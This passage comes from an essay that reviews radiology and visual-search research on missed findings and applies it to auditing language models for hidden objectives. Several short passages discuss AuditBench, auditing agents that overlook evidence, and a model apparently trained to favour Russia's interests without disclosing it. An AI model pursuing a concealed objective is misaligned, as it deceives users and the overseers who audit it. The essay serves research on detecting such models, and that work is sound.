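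In the most detailed breakdown that Brady cites, Kim and Mansfield sorted 1,269 errors that doctors at a US Army medical centre had discussed at case conferences over eight years. In 42%, the abnormality was visible and the radiologist simply did not report it. Another 22% were satisfaction of search, a failure to keep looking after a first finding. In 7%, the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series, and in 6% the radiologist had relied on an earlier report that was wrong. Only errors that somebody had discovered could reach a conference, so the shares may differ among errors that nobody has noticed.

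One could sort an auditor's misses in much the same way, using a log of the conversations and internal features they opened. Some hidden objectives would never have come up in anything the auditor read. Others would have appeared only briefly, and some the auditor would have considered and rejected. In AuditBench, one investigating agent had the evidence in front of it when it saw features related to programming contests, but it went on asking general questions about puzzles. More reading time would help with objectives that never came up, but would do little for those the auditor considered and rejected.

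### Readers who contradict themselves

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. *Let us talk about mistakes*, a review of errors in radiology, describes how Garland had a panel of experts rate 5,000 chest films. Different readers disagreed on 30% of the films, and individual readers disagreed with their own earlier ratings on 21%. In the Massachusetts General Hospital study described earlier, radiologists seriously disagreed with their own reports slightly more often than with their colleagues'. But each comparison used only 30 scans, far too few to show that radiologists disagree with themselves more than with each other.

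When radiologists disagree about a scan, it doesn't always mean that one of them missed something, but researchers sometimes conflate the two. Brady reports that radiologists disagreed about 31–37% of CT scans of cancer patients, and Conti and colleagues quote the same figure as the diagnostic error rate for CT and similar scans. When two readers differ, one may have missed a tumour, the other may have reported one that isn't there, or both may have seen the same spot and judged it differently. These differences still matter. In the cancer study, they changed the recorded stage of the disease in 19% of cases and the treatment in up to 23%.

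Radiologists' disagreement with their own earlier readings indicates that part of their error is random. The film has not changed between the two readings, so something in the reader has, perhaps the order in which they looked at things or the amount of evidence they wanted that day. The disagreement rate does not include tumours that a reader overlooks every time, because the two readings agree.

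Tiredness adds to random error, though experience seems to protect against this up to a point. In one experiment that Waite and colleagues describe, trainees became worse at detecting nodules on CT after a day of reading, while senior radiologists did not. After an overnight shift, radiologists missed more fractures and also raised more false alarms. This means they had become worse at telling broken bones from sound ones, since a change in their threshold for reporting a fracture would alone have raised one rate and lowered the other.

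Radiologists' skill at searching medical images does not transfer far. In another experiment described in the same review, they were no better than other people at finding the character in *Where's Waldo?*, a children's picture book. This supports the task-specific view of what we can learn about audits from miss rates, at least as far as ability goes, because years of practice made radiologists good at finding the kind of thing they had practised finding.

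### What a second reader or a computer adds

Forrest and Friedman advised having a second, independent observer look at each film, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Chotai and colleagues say this is routine at their institution and give examples of cancers it caught. A 41-year-old woman had a slight distortion of the breast tissue that appeared in only one of the two standard views. One reader did not report it, but the other called her back, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer. In a 52-year-old woman, the first reader did not report a patch near the edge of the image. The second did, and an MRI and a biopsy confirmed cancer after an ultrasound showed nothing.

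A second reader adds less than they would if the two readers' misses were independent, because both find the same cases difficult and they often share information. In Brady's breakdown, 6% of errors came from a later reader relying on an earlier report and repeating its mistake. A second reader with more specialised knowledge can change more. When specialist neuroradiologists re-read brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. These included findings the general radiologists had wrongly reported as well as ones they had missed.

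Double reading takes twice as many readings as single reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Conti and colleagues describe MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of an arrangement that needs fewer readings. Lång and colleagues published a first analysis of the trial in 2023. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists saw the marks only after looking at the images without them.

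Screening found 244 cancers in the group with AI support, or 6.1 per 1,000 women, and 203 in the other group, or 5.1 per 1,000. Recalls and false positives did not rise, and the reading workload fell by almost half. Finding more cancers without more false alarms means that reading with AI support separated cancers from healthy tissue better, rather than just flagging more scans.

Random assignment should have given both groups in the trial about the same number of cancers, so comparing them also provides a rough check on double reading. The comparison suggests that two radiologists without AI missed at least 16% of the cancers that AI-supported reading could find. The true figure could be higher, since neither group's total includes cancers that everyone missed. It could also be lower, since the gap of 41 cancers is only about twice its standard error. Of those 41, 22 were in situ cancers,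 which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have harmed the patient. Without them the gap shrinks to 19, which could easily be chance. Conti and colleagues also note that detecting more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die.

Earlier software did much worse in practice. Computer-aided detection, which American regulators approved in 1998, marked suspicious areas in much the same way. A later study of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006 found that radiologists who used the software flagged more healthy women, but the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant and the cancer detection rate did not improve. The study analysed records and was not a randomised trial, so the clinics with the software may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows that a tool can make radiologists more suspicious without making them better at telling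 cancer from healthy tissue.

Software can both catch and cause misses. In Chotai and colleagues' article, a radiologist on a busy day passed a 44-year-old woman's mammogram as normal. An AI program then flagged an area as having a 38% likelihood of cancer, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. Conti and colleagues imagine a hurried radiologist who sees no flags from the software and signs off a mammogram with a small tumour on it, which they call automation bias. MASAI's rule that radiologists look at a mammogram before seeing the software's marks gives some protection against this, but only one radiologist read the mammograms that the software had scored low.

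## Whether finding one problem makes inspectors miss the next

Satisfaction of search accounted for about 280 (22%) of the 1,269 errors that Kim and Mansfield sorted. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that the share may be as high as a third for certain kinds of reading error. Both figures are shares of errors, not miss rates. To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many further abnormalities there were to find after the radiologists found a first, and nobody recorded that. If there were 1,000, the radiologists missed 28% of them, and if there were 10,000, they missed less than 3%.

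The 280 also include abnormalities that the radiologist would have missed on any film, whether or not it showed something else. *Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists* (Pennig, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard it is to separate these from misses caused by finding something else first. Three radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in brain scans of 104 patients with bleeding around the brain. The patients had 126 aneurysms, so 22 were additional to a patient's first. Counting each aneurysm once per reader, the radiologists missed 10 of 312 first aneurysms (3%) and 35 of 66 additional ones (53%). A program that searched the same scans missed about 14% of both kinds, so the additional ones do not seem to have been harder to see, at least for software. But the radiologists knew that every scan contained at least one aneurysm,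 so they had a reason to keep looking until they found one and much less reason to look for a second.

### The same abnormality, with and without another

W. J. Tuddenham, in 1962, and M. J. Smith, in a 1967 book on error in radiology, proposed that radiologists who find an abnormality become satisfied that they understand the image and stop looking. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) were the first to test this in a laboratory, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*. They took X-rays that showed an abnormality and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. They then compared how well readers detected the original abnormality in the two versions. Since that abnormality was identical in both, only the nodule could explain a difference.

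Adding the nodule significantly reduced detection, as measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as an inspector's threshold moves from strict to loose. A larger area means the inspector separates abnormal from normal better, whatever the threshold.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the 1990 experiment together with a similar one from 2000. At the midpoint of the thresholds that readers used, readers found 52% of the original abnormalities without the nodule and 45% with it. The reanalysis also showed that adding the nodule made readers more reluctant to report anything else, which the earlier analyses had overlooked.

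In a new experiment for the same paper, 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, with and without an added nodule. Half of the images showed some other abnormality. With the nodule, readers found 29% of these abnormalities instead of 35%, and their rate of false reports of other abnormalities fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. The area under the curve did not change. The readers' ability, calculated as d′, was about 0.8 without the nodule and 0.9 with it, so they missed more only because they wanted stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality. Some of this reluctance may have been sensible. The abnormalities ranged from pneumonia and tuberculosis to gallstones and extra ribs, and a radiologist who has just seen a possible tumour may not think an extra rib worth mentioning. Berbaum and colleagues do not know why the effect on ability had disappeared, but suggest that changes in training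 and practice may have contributed.

### Why a first find might matter

Radiologists seem to keep searching after they find one abnormality, yet they can still miss another. If they stopped once satisfied, they would spend less time on films with two abnormalities, because they would come across one of them sooner. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tested this by timing ten observers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991). In a typical reading of 46 seconds, the observers found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the original abnormality after 25. They spent the same total time on films with one, two or no abnormalities, but the nodule still made them less accurate. Eye tracking gave a similar result. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum found that readers spent 7.8 seconds looking at the abnormalities they missed when there was a nodule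 and 7.5 seconds when there was not.

Equal total times do not rule out early stopping, however. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that the total includes time spent examining and reporting the first find, so a reader could search less and still take as long overall. They cite a later chest CT study by Berbaum's group in which this seems to have happened. Readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and about 12 seconds less on all the others. In an experiment by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists did finish sooner when a film had two abnormalities. But that result is hard to interpret because they had at most 30 seconds per film and ran out of time on more than 80% of the films.

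A first find may instead lead the searcher to look for more of the same, which psychologists call a perceptual set. Radiologists who read images of patients with several injuries missed fewer second fractures when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. However, major and minor fractures differ in more than appearance. Biggs and colleagues tested similarity more directly with a simulated baggage search that had nearly 100 possible targets. People missed the second target most often when it differed from the first, less often when the two shared a colour or category, and least often when they were identical, such as two pistols. A first find raised the miss rate even when the targets were identical, so a perceptual set cannot be the whole explanation.

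The remaining proposal is that a found target uses up attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Cain and Mitroff tested this by removing the first target from the screen as soon as the searcher found it, and searchers then missed fewer second targets. Adamo and others found that people often missed a second target if they looked at it 200–500 milliseconds after the first. Psychologists had already seen this lapse, called the attentional blink, in people watching a rapid stream of letters or pictures. People with longer attentional blinks and people who were worse at sustained attention also missed more second targets. Clutter around a second target made it harder to detect, although clutter around a lone target made no difference.

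Adamo and colleagues try to explain these findings together using the attentional template, the mental picture of what a person is searching for. An experienced searcher can keep a familiar template in long-term memory, which takes little effort. Finding a target puts a copy of it into working memory as a new template, which leaves less capacity for recognising anything else and draws attention towards similar things. The new template fades after a while, so people who keep searching recover. The theory predicts that people will at first miss dissimilar targets more often than similar ones, and that the difference will shrink the longer they search. When Adamo and colleagues proposed the theory in 2021, they called it largely untested. It gives early stopping only a small role, so the experiment that Hollingworth and colleagues published in 2026 challenges it.

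### Choosing what to compare with

Psychologists took up the problem about 20 years after the first radiology experiment, and many of them measured it in a way that exaggerated it. They compared how often people found a lone target with how often they found a second target after a first. But searchers tend to find the easier target first, so the second is usually the harder one. If people find 90% of easy targets and 50% of hard ones, and an experimenter uses equal numbers of each, they will find 70% of lone targets on average. When a display contains one of each, they will usually find the easy one first and then the hard one about half the time. The experimenter sees a drop of 20 percentage points, even though finding the first target did not make the second harder to find.

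One correction is to use matched sets of three displays, one with both targets and two in which a neutral item replaces one of them. Researchers then compare each second target with the same target shown alone in the same place. Berbaum did something similar with X-rays in 1990, except that he counted the original abnormality whether readers found it before or after the nodule. His method avoids the selection problem but could hide part of the effect, because it averages readings in which the nodule was found first with those in which it was found second.

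Matched displays do not remove the bias completely, since chance also affects which target a person finds first. Becker and colleagues therefore worked out how often people should find a second target if finding the first had no effect. Let *a* be the chance of finding target A, and *q* the share of double finds in which target B came first. Among displays in which the searcher found B, they go on to find A in a share *aq* and miss it in a share 1 − *a*. The rest, in which they found A first, do not count. The expected rate is therefore

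*aq* / (*aq* + 1 − *a*).

Adamo and colleagues list the effect sizes that four methods produced from the same data, measured in standard deviations. The early comparison with lone targets gave 0.93. Counting only displays in which the more visible target was found first gave 1.63, matching the displays gave 1.50, and Becker's formula gave 0.95. The effect was reliable with all four methods, but the largest estimate was about 1.75 times the smallest.

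### Virtual mammograms and ghosts in the forest

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, used software to generate breast images with up to two lesions, each either a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium). They made 15 matched sets of three images and seven images without lesions. Thirty-four residents, fellows and radiologists with experience of breast imaging and 42 undergraduates with none searched the images. The searchers found 52.2% of lone lesions but only 29.6% of second lesions, and the drop was about the same in both groups.

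This drop of 22.6 points probably overstates the effect, because the study used matching without Becker's formula. If neither lesion tended to come first, *q* is one half, and people who find 52% of lesions should find about 35% of second ones even if finding the first had no effect. The real drop would then be about 6 points. If one lesion nearly always came first, the expected rate would be closer to 52% and more of the drop would be real.

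Experience did matter when the two lesions differed. Undergraduates found 37% of second lesions when they were the same kind as the first and 19% when they were the other kind, as the template theory predicts. The experienced group found just under 30% of each. They took longer to find a second lesion of the other kind (5.7 seconds after the first, against 3.9 for the same kind), so the first lesion may still have guided their search. Perhaps they switched templates sooner than the undergraduates because they knew that masses and calcifications often occur together. The images were a poor test of expertise in other respects, because all the masses were identical and so were all the calcifications. Experienced searchers clicked on a place with no lesion in 56% of the images analysed, compared with 63% for undergraduates.

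Hollingworth and colleagues hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, in a task called "Ghosts in the Forest". Each scene had no faces, one or two, and each face was either obvious or faint. In the first experiment, 60 people without radiology training had half an hour to search 60 scenes. They found 58.3% of faint faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one. When they had found the obvious face, they found the faint one 46.2% of the time, compared with an expected 55.4% after correction with a version of Becker's formula. In the second experiment, 18 radiologists found 68.5% of faint faces alone and 50.0% alongside an obvious one.

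Excluding reporting time, Hollingworth and colleagues found that untrained searchers spent 16.5 seconds searching when they missed a lone faint face, but only 12.8 seconds when they found an obvious face and missed the faint one. People who searched longer after finding an obvious face tended to have a smaller satisfaction of search effect. The correlation was −0.32, so search time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the effect between people, and a correlation cannot show that making people search longer would help. The radiologists also stopped sooner after finding an obvious face, but that experiment had fewer than half the participants needed for a reliable result.

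Stopping early may also have been reasonable. In the first experiment, 12 of the 36 scenes with an obvious face also had a faint one, as did 12 of the 24 scenes without an obvious face. The chance that a faint face remained was therefore one in three for someone who had found an obvious face and one in two for someone who had found none. Nobody told the participants these odds, but in an earlier experiment by Stothart and Brockmole, people who expected a second target searched longer for it.

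The miss rates below are for the same target when it appears alone and when it appears with another target. Only the mammogram figure is limited to cases where the searcher found the other target first.

| Experiment | Searchers | Missed alone | Missed with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berbaum and colleagues, chest films from 1990 and 2000 | Radiology readers | 48% | 55% |
| Berbaum and colleagues, digital chest images from 2015 | Radiologists | 65% | 71% |
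| Adamo and colleagues, virtual mammograms | Experienced and novice | 48% | 70% |
| Hollingworth and colleagues, faces in forests | Untrained | 42% | 52% |
| Hollingworth and colleagues, faces in forests | Radiologists | 31% | 50% |

### Remedies

Tuddenham suggested that radiologists should search films in a fixed order, and later researchers tried checklists, both written and spoken aloud. Checklists can help people look for a single target, but Adamo and colleagues appear to conclude that they did not reduce second-target misses. (Their sentence on this seems to be missing a "not".)

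Making abnormalities more visible also failed to prevent misses. In contrast imaging, doctors give the patient a substance that makes some organs stand out. *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, began from the finding that radiologists then report fewer of the abnormalities that a plain film would also show. The bright areas probably draw attention away from the rest of the image. Computer-aided detection made no difference in one experiment, though Adamo and colleagues cite another study whose results may conflict with this.

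Talking through the search worked better. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 20 observers described aloud which parts of 58 chest films they were looking at and what seemed suspicious. Finding one abnormality then interfered less with finding others, possibly because speaking made the observers search more deliberately. Their descriptions also suggested that when they missed an abnormality, they had usually failed to recognise it rather than considered and rejected it.

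In the laboratory, people also do better if the first target disappears once they have found it, or if they see the display again later without it. Software could perhaps cover up a tumour on a film after the radiologist has marked it. Once Pennig and colleagues showed them the results of a separate search by software, the radiologists in the aneurysm study found 30 of the 35 additional aneurysms they had missed. The program kept searching after it found one aneurysm, though it also marked 87 places where there was none.

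### An auditor who has found a harmless oddity

An auditor might discover early on that a model uses too many double negatives and that the habit is harmless. We can only infer how this would affect the rest of the audit, because the experiments tested people who looked at images for seconds or minutes. The attentional blink lasts half a second, so it can hardly matter to someone who spends days on a model. Early stopping could matter, because the audit has to end at some point and the auditor already has something to report. A perceptual set could matter too, if the auditor keeps looking for other quirks of style while the hidden objective concerns which users the model helps. Auditing agents sometimes fix on an early hypothesis in a similar way. The 2015 experiment with chest images suggests that the auditor might also see signs of the objective but be less willing to report them, perhaps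 attributing them to the harmless habit.

If the effect were as large in audits as in the experiments on chest images and faces, it would add 6 to 19 percentage points to the miss rate. An auditor who would otherwise miss 30% of hidden objectives would then miss 36–49% of them in models with a distracting oddity. Whether the auditor should search longer after finding an oddity depends on how often oddities and hidden objectives occur together, which nobody knows. If careless training tends to produce both, finding an oddity is a reason to keep looking for a hidden objective.

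A second auditor who has not heard about the oddity could start fresh, like a searcher whose first target has been removed. Training the oddity out of the model would be closer to the laboratory remedy, but it might also change the hidden objective or make it harder to find.

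## Whether experts see what they are not looking for

Unlike a radiologist who reports one nodule and overlooks another, an auditor may be looking for the wrong kind of problem, such as flattery in a model whose hidden objective concerns something quite different. In the closest experiments, people are shown something they have no reason to expect. Many fail to notice it, although it is plainly visible, because their attention is on another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a group in white shirts passes a ball, and about half do not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

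What people notice depends partly on what they are attending to. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes computer versions of the task in which people follow black shapes around a screen and ignore white ones. They notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they follow the white shapes. About 30% of people missed a red cross among the black and white shapes, so people do not always notice something that looks unusual.

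### A gorilla in the lungs

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. The radiologists then answered three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. Twenty of the 24 (83%) had not noticed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

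Radiologists look at most of the nodules they miss, as they do with other abnormalities. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which clinicians searched chest X-rays for nodules. They never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed, looked briefly at 25%, and examined and wrongly dismissed 45%. A record of where someone looked therefore cannot show that they would have reported what was there.

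Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training. They found fewer nodules than the radiologists did, and none of them noticed the gorilla. This is weak evidence that training helps people notice it, because only four of the 49 participants did. If training made no difference, all four would still have been radiologists about one time in 20.

A gorilla on a chest scan has no clinical meaning, so a radiologist who ignores it may be working well. Robson and Tangen (2023) defend this reading in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen think the analysts had learned to filter out whatever did not help them match the prints.

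### Findings that matter to the patient

Williams and colleagues answered the objection by testing whether radiologists would notice unexpected disease instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest CT scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) did not report the mass and 15 (30%) did not report the nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would notice.

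The mass lay outside the chest wall, where a lung nodule cannot be. Ignoring such regions usually saves time and does little harm. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists covered only 26% of the lung tissue on average, yet 75% of the nodules lay in the part they covered. Skipping unlikely regions makes radiologists efficient at finding nodules, but it may also explain why they missed the mass.

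Although the reason for a miss makes no difference to the patient, this was not strictly a test of inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that scans sometimes contain incidental findings, so they may have reserved some attention for them. Having two findings also complicates the count, because someone who notices one may start looking for others, or may feel satisfied and stop.

Another study compared radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for with radiologists who did not. All 60 patients had bleeding in the brain and a further kind of lesion on their MRI scans. Neuroradiologists reading the scans in the routine way missed the further lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found none in an average of 4.5 patients (about 7.5%). Some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to report lesions. The comparison included no patients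 without these lesions, so we cannot tell how many false alarms that readiness would have caused.

### An eye examination in a CT report

Auditors mostly read text, and one experiment tested whether doctors notice something out of place in written reports. In *Don't blink* (2021), Kates, Perche and colleagues recruited 90 physicians at teaching conferences and gave them 12 minutes to read four radiology reports, describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and suggest what to do next. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about the bones. For some physicians it was a normal eye examination, stating that the pupils reacted to light. For the others it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that warns the listener not to blink.

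Of the 90, 43 (48%) mentioned the sentence. The eye examination was missed by 36 of the 46 who received it (78%), and the television quote by 11 of the 44 who received it (25%). (The paper's methods and table differ on which group received which sentence, but the percentages fit only this assignment.) Readers were much better at catching a sentence that sounded wrong than one that was in the wrong place. The eye examination would be normal elsewhere in a patient's notes, but a CT scan cannot show how pupils react to light.

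The 78% may overstate how often the physicians failed to see the sentence. Nobody asked them directly whether they had noticed anything odd, and a normal eye examination is not an abnormality, so some may have seen it and thought it not worth writing down. But they were reading in a quiet room, and would probably miss more on a busy ward. Only one physician proposed contacting the radiology department about the sentence. Senior doctors mentioned it more often than residents did (61% against 43%), but in a sample this small the gap could easily be chance. Colleagues who helped test the materials found the inserted text readily when the researchers told them to look for it.

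A hidden objective expressed in fluent, helpful prose is probably more like the eye examination than the television quote. Any single answer from the AuditBench model that slightly favours Russia's interests could pass for an ordinary opinion.

### How consistent the studies are, and whether experience protects

The 2024 review found only 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine. Five were about radiology and four about augmented reality, in which surgeons see computer graphics laid over the patient's body. The rest covered nursing, anaesthesia and surgery. The review does not include Kates and colleagues.

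Every paper that reported rates found that some people missed the unexpected item, but the rates varied widely. In an online survey, De Cassai and colleagues showed 699 anaesthetists and residents a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the heart's shadow, and 95% did not report it. Greig and colleagues showed 142 people a video of a simulated cardiac arrest in which the patient's oxygen supply was disconnected, and 76% missed the disconnection. Ho and colleagues had medical students and anaesthetists watch an operation on a simulated patient whose head moved.

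| Study | Who was watching or reading | Unexpected item | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | Radiologists | Gorilla | 83% |
| Drew and colleagues | People without medical training | Gorilla | 100% |
| De Cassai and colleagues | Anaesthetists and residents | Gorilla's head | 95% |
| Greig and colleagues | People with varied resuscitation training | Disconnected oxygen | 76% |
| Williams and colleagues | Radiologists | Breast mass | 66% |
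| Williams and colleagues | Radiologists | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |
| Ho and colleagues | Anaesthetists | Patient's head movement | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues | Medical students | Patient's head movement | 17% |
| Kates and colleagues | Physicians | Eye examination | 78% |
| Kates and colleagues | Physicians | Television quote | 25% |

For each of the 14 papers, the review found at least one reason to doubt that the paper had measured inattentional blindness. The most common reason was that a study used several unexpected items and did not report which one people noticed first. Someone who has spotted a gorilla in one X-ray will look for gorillas in the next, so later ones are no longer unexpected. The studies consistently found that experts miss visible and important things while doing something else, but they can't be used to estimate a typical rate.

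Some augmented reality studies found that aids which improve performance on the main task can make people less likely to notice other things. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Those with the augmented view steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 who used a standard display. A later experiment, in which participants only watched a video, did not find this effect. It did find an effect of workload, as only 8% of people who were counting instrument movements noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who had nothing to count. An interpretability tool that highlights certain features of a model could have a similar side effect, especially if it takes effort to operate, but nobody seems to have tested this.

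On average, experts miss unexpected items nearly as often as novices. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants from various fields and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The odds ratio was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28). If 62% of novices miss something, that interval is consistent with an expert miss rate of about 42% to 68%. Whether the item was relevant to the experts' work made no notable difference.

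Experts did better than novices in some studies and worse in others. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Ho's anaesthetists did much worse than the students, perhaps because they were concentrating on the heart and lungs. On average, though, experts miss unexpected things almost as often as novices do. The cause may therefore be a limit that most people share, which gives the transfer view some support. But expertise greatly improves the search for a known target and seems to do little for noticing an unexpected one, which fits the task-specific view. The 2024 review suggests that training helps mainly by teaching people to expect things that would otherwise surprise them.

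### When the target is rare

People also miss things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory demonstrated this low-prevalence effect with simulated baggage. (Wolfe also worked on the gorilla study and *Normal blindness*.) The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

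In another laboratory experiment, about half the images contained a target, but some kinds of target were rarer than others. People missed 11% of the kind that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of the kind in 10%, and 52% of the kind in 1%, so finding plenty of targets overall did not keep them alert to the rare ones. Lack of practice did not explain the effect either. People missed 41% of 40 targets spread over 4,000 images, but only 11% of the 34 targets in the first 100 images of a series in which targets were common.

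Targets much rarer than 1% are hard to study in a laboratory, because volunteers would have to look at thousands of empty images. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for prohibited items. Players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so it fell by roughly the same amount each time the frequency halved. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the analysis drew on about 200 million searches and that Mitroff has since replicated the effect several times. Players have much less at stake than screeners do, but the pattern matches the laboratory results.

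About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, and fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. Each specific kind of unwanted goal in language models could likewise be much rarer than unwanted goals as a whole.

### Known cancers in the clinic's daily work

This behaviour is harder to establish in professionals at work, because nobody knows how many tumours they have missed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, got round this by placing 100 mammograms with known outcomes among the routine ones at a Boston hospital. Fifty showed cancers confirmed by biopsy, some of which were found only one or two years after the mammogram. The other 50 came from women with no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

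The researchers gave the mammograms fictitious names and added them to the workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. Each mammogram went to one radiologist, and each radiologist read about eight on average. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

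In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the later session, when half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the session, and seven were found by all six. So all 15 were visible, although six readers have a better chance of finding a cancer than one does.

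Evans and colleagues could not change prevalence alone. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in time pressure, in the stakes for real patients and in whether the radiologists knew they were being tested. Isolating the effect of prevalence is impractical, because raising it to 50% in the clinic would alert the radiologists, and lowering it to 1% in a laboratory would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause of the extra misses, because it should have been higher with real patients. Their study is good evidence that radiologists miss more cancers at work than in the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that rarity causes the whole increase.

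### Stricter standards or shorter searches

Some of the effect is a sensible response to rarity. In signal detection theory, an inspector who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should report a case only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a problem case as from a sound one, where

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and *p* is the prevalence. If misses and false alarms cost the same, β is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. An inspector with a d′ of 2.12, like the invented one at the start, would then miss about 14% of problems when they are common and 87% when they are rare. Nearly everything is sound in the second case, so reporting almost nothing produces the fewest errors. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β returns to 1 and the inspector should be no stricter than before. The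 effect is harmful in cancer screening because the costs of the two errors are so unequal.

Other misses happen because people stop too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets in laboratory searches to people answering that there was no target without having looked at it. When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer items and answer faster. They also misjudge how much they have covered. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people searched a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on the places where they had looked. They were no better at this than at guessing where someone else would have looked.

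The mammogram study allows a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. The radiologists' d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory session and 1.4 in the clinic. If their d′ had stayed at 1.8 and they had only become strict enough to lower false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers instead of 30%. By this estimate, stricter standards explain about 5 of the 18 extra percentage points, and the rest reflects poorer detection, perhaps from shorter searches. But the clinic's false alarm rate comes from only 10 false alarms on 50 cancer-free mammograms. With five false alarms instead of 10, stricter standards would explain the whole rise.

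Other evidence from radiologists supports the stricter standard. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur's group in which prevalence did not change the readers' ability, measured by the area under the ROC curve, but did change how confident they were that a case was abnormal.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with ordinary volunteers which suggest that the threshold matters even after a thorough search. When people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Everyone had to keep looking until they had a candidate, and that candidate was often the real target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

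A third possible cause is a slip of the hand. Someone who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times may press it again before taking in what is on the screen. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, found that volunteers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Slips cannot explain the whole effect, because Wolfe's laboratory found that it remained when people had to wait before answering. Slips also would not explain much in radiology, where readers write reports and can go back to an image.

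Short searches seem to account for most of the extra misses in quick laboratory tasks. Among radiologists, there is better evidence for stricter standards than for short searches, although the study in the clinic is consistent with both. The evidence therefore does not support a fixed split between the two causes.

### What has reduced misses of rare targets

Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, among them showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, filming them and splitting each display into halves. Studies of having two people search have had conflicting results. Wolfe's laboratory tried seven changes and only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people after each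 answer whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. The laboratory again found a benefit when it studied airport screeners, who detected more rare targets, and were more willing to report them, after a period in which targets had been common.

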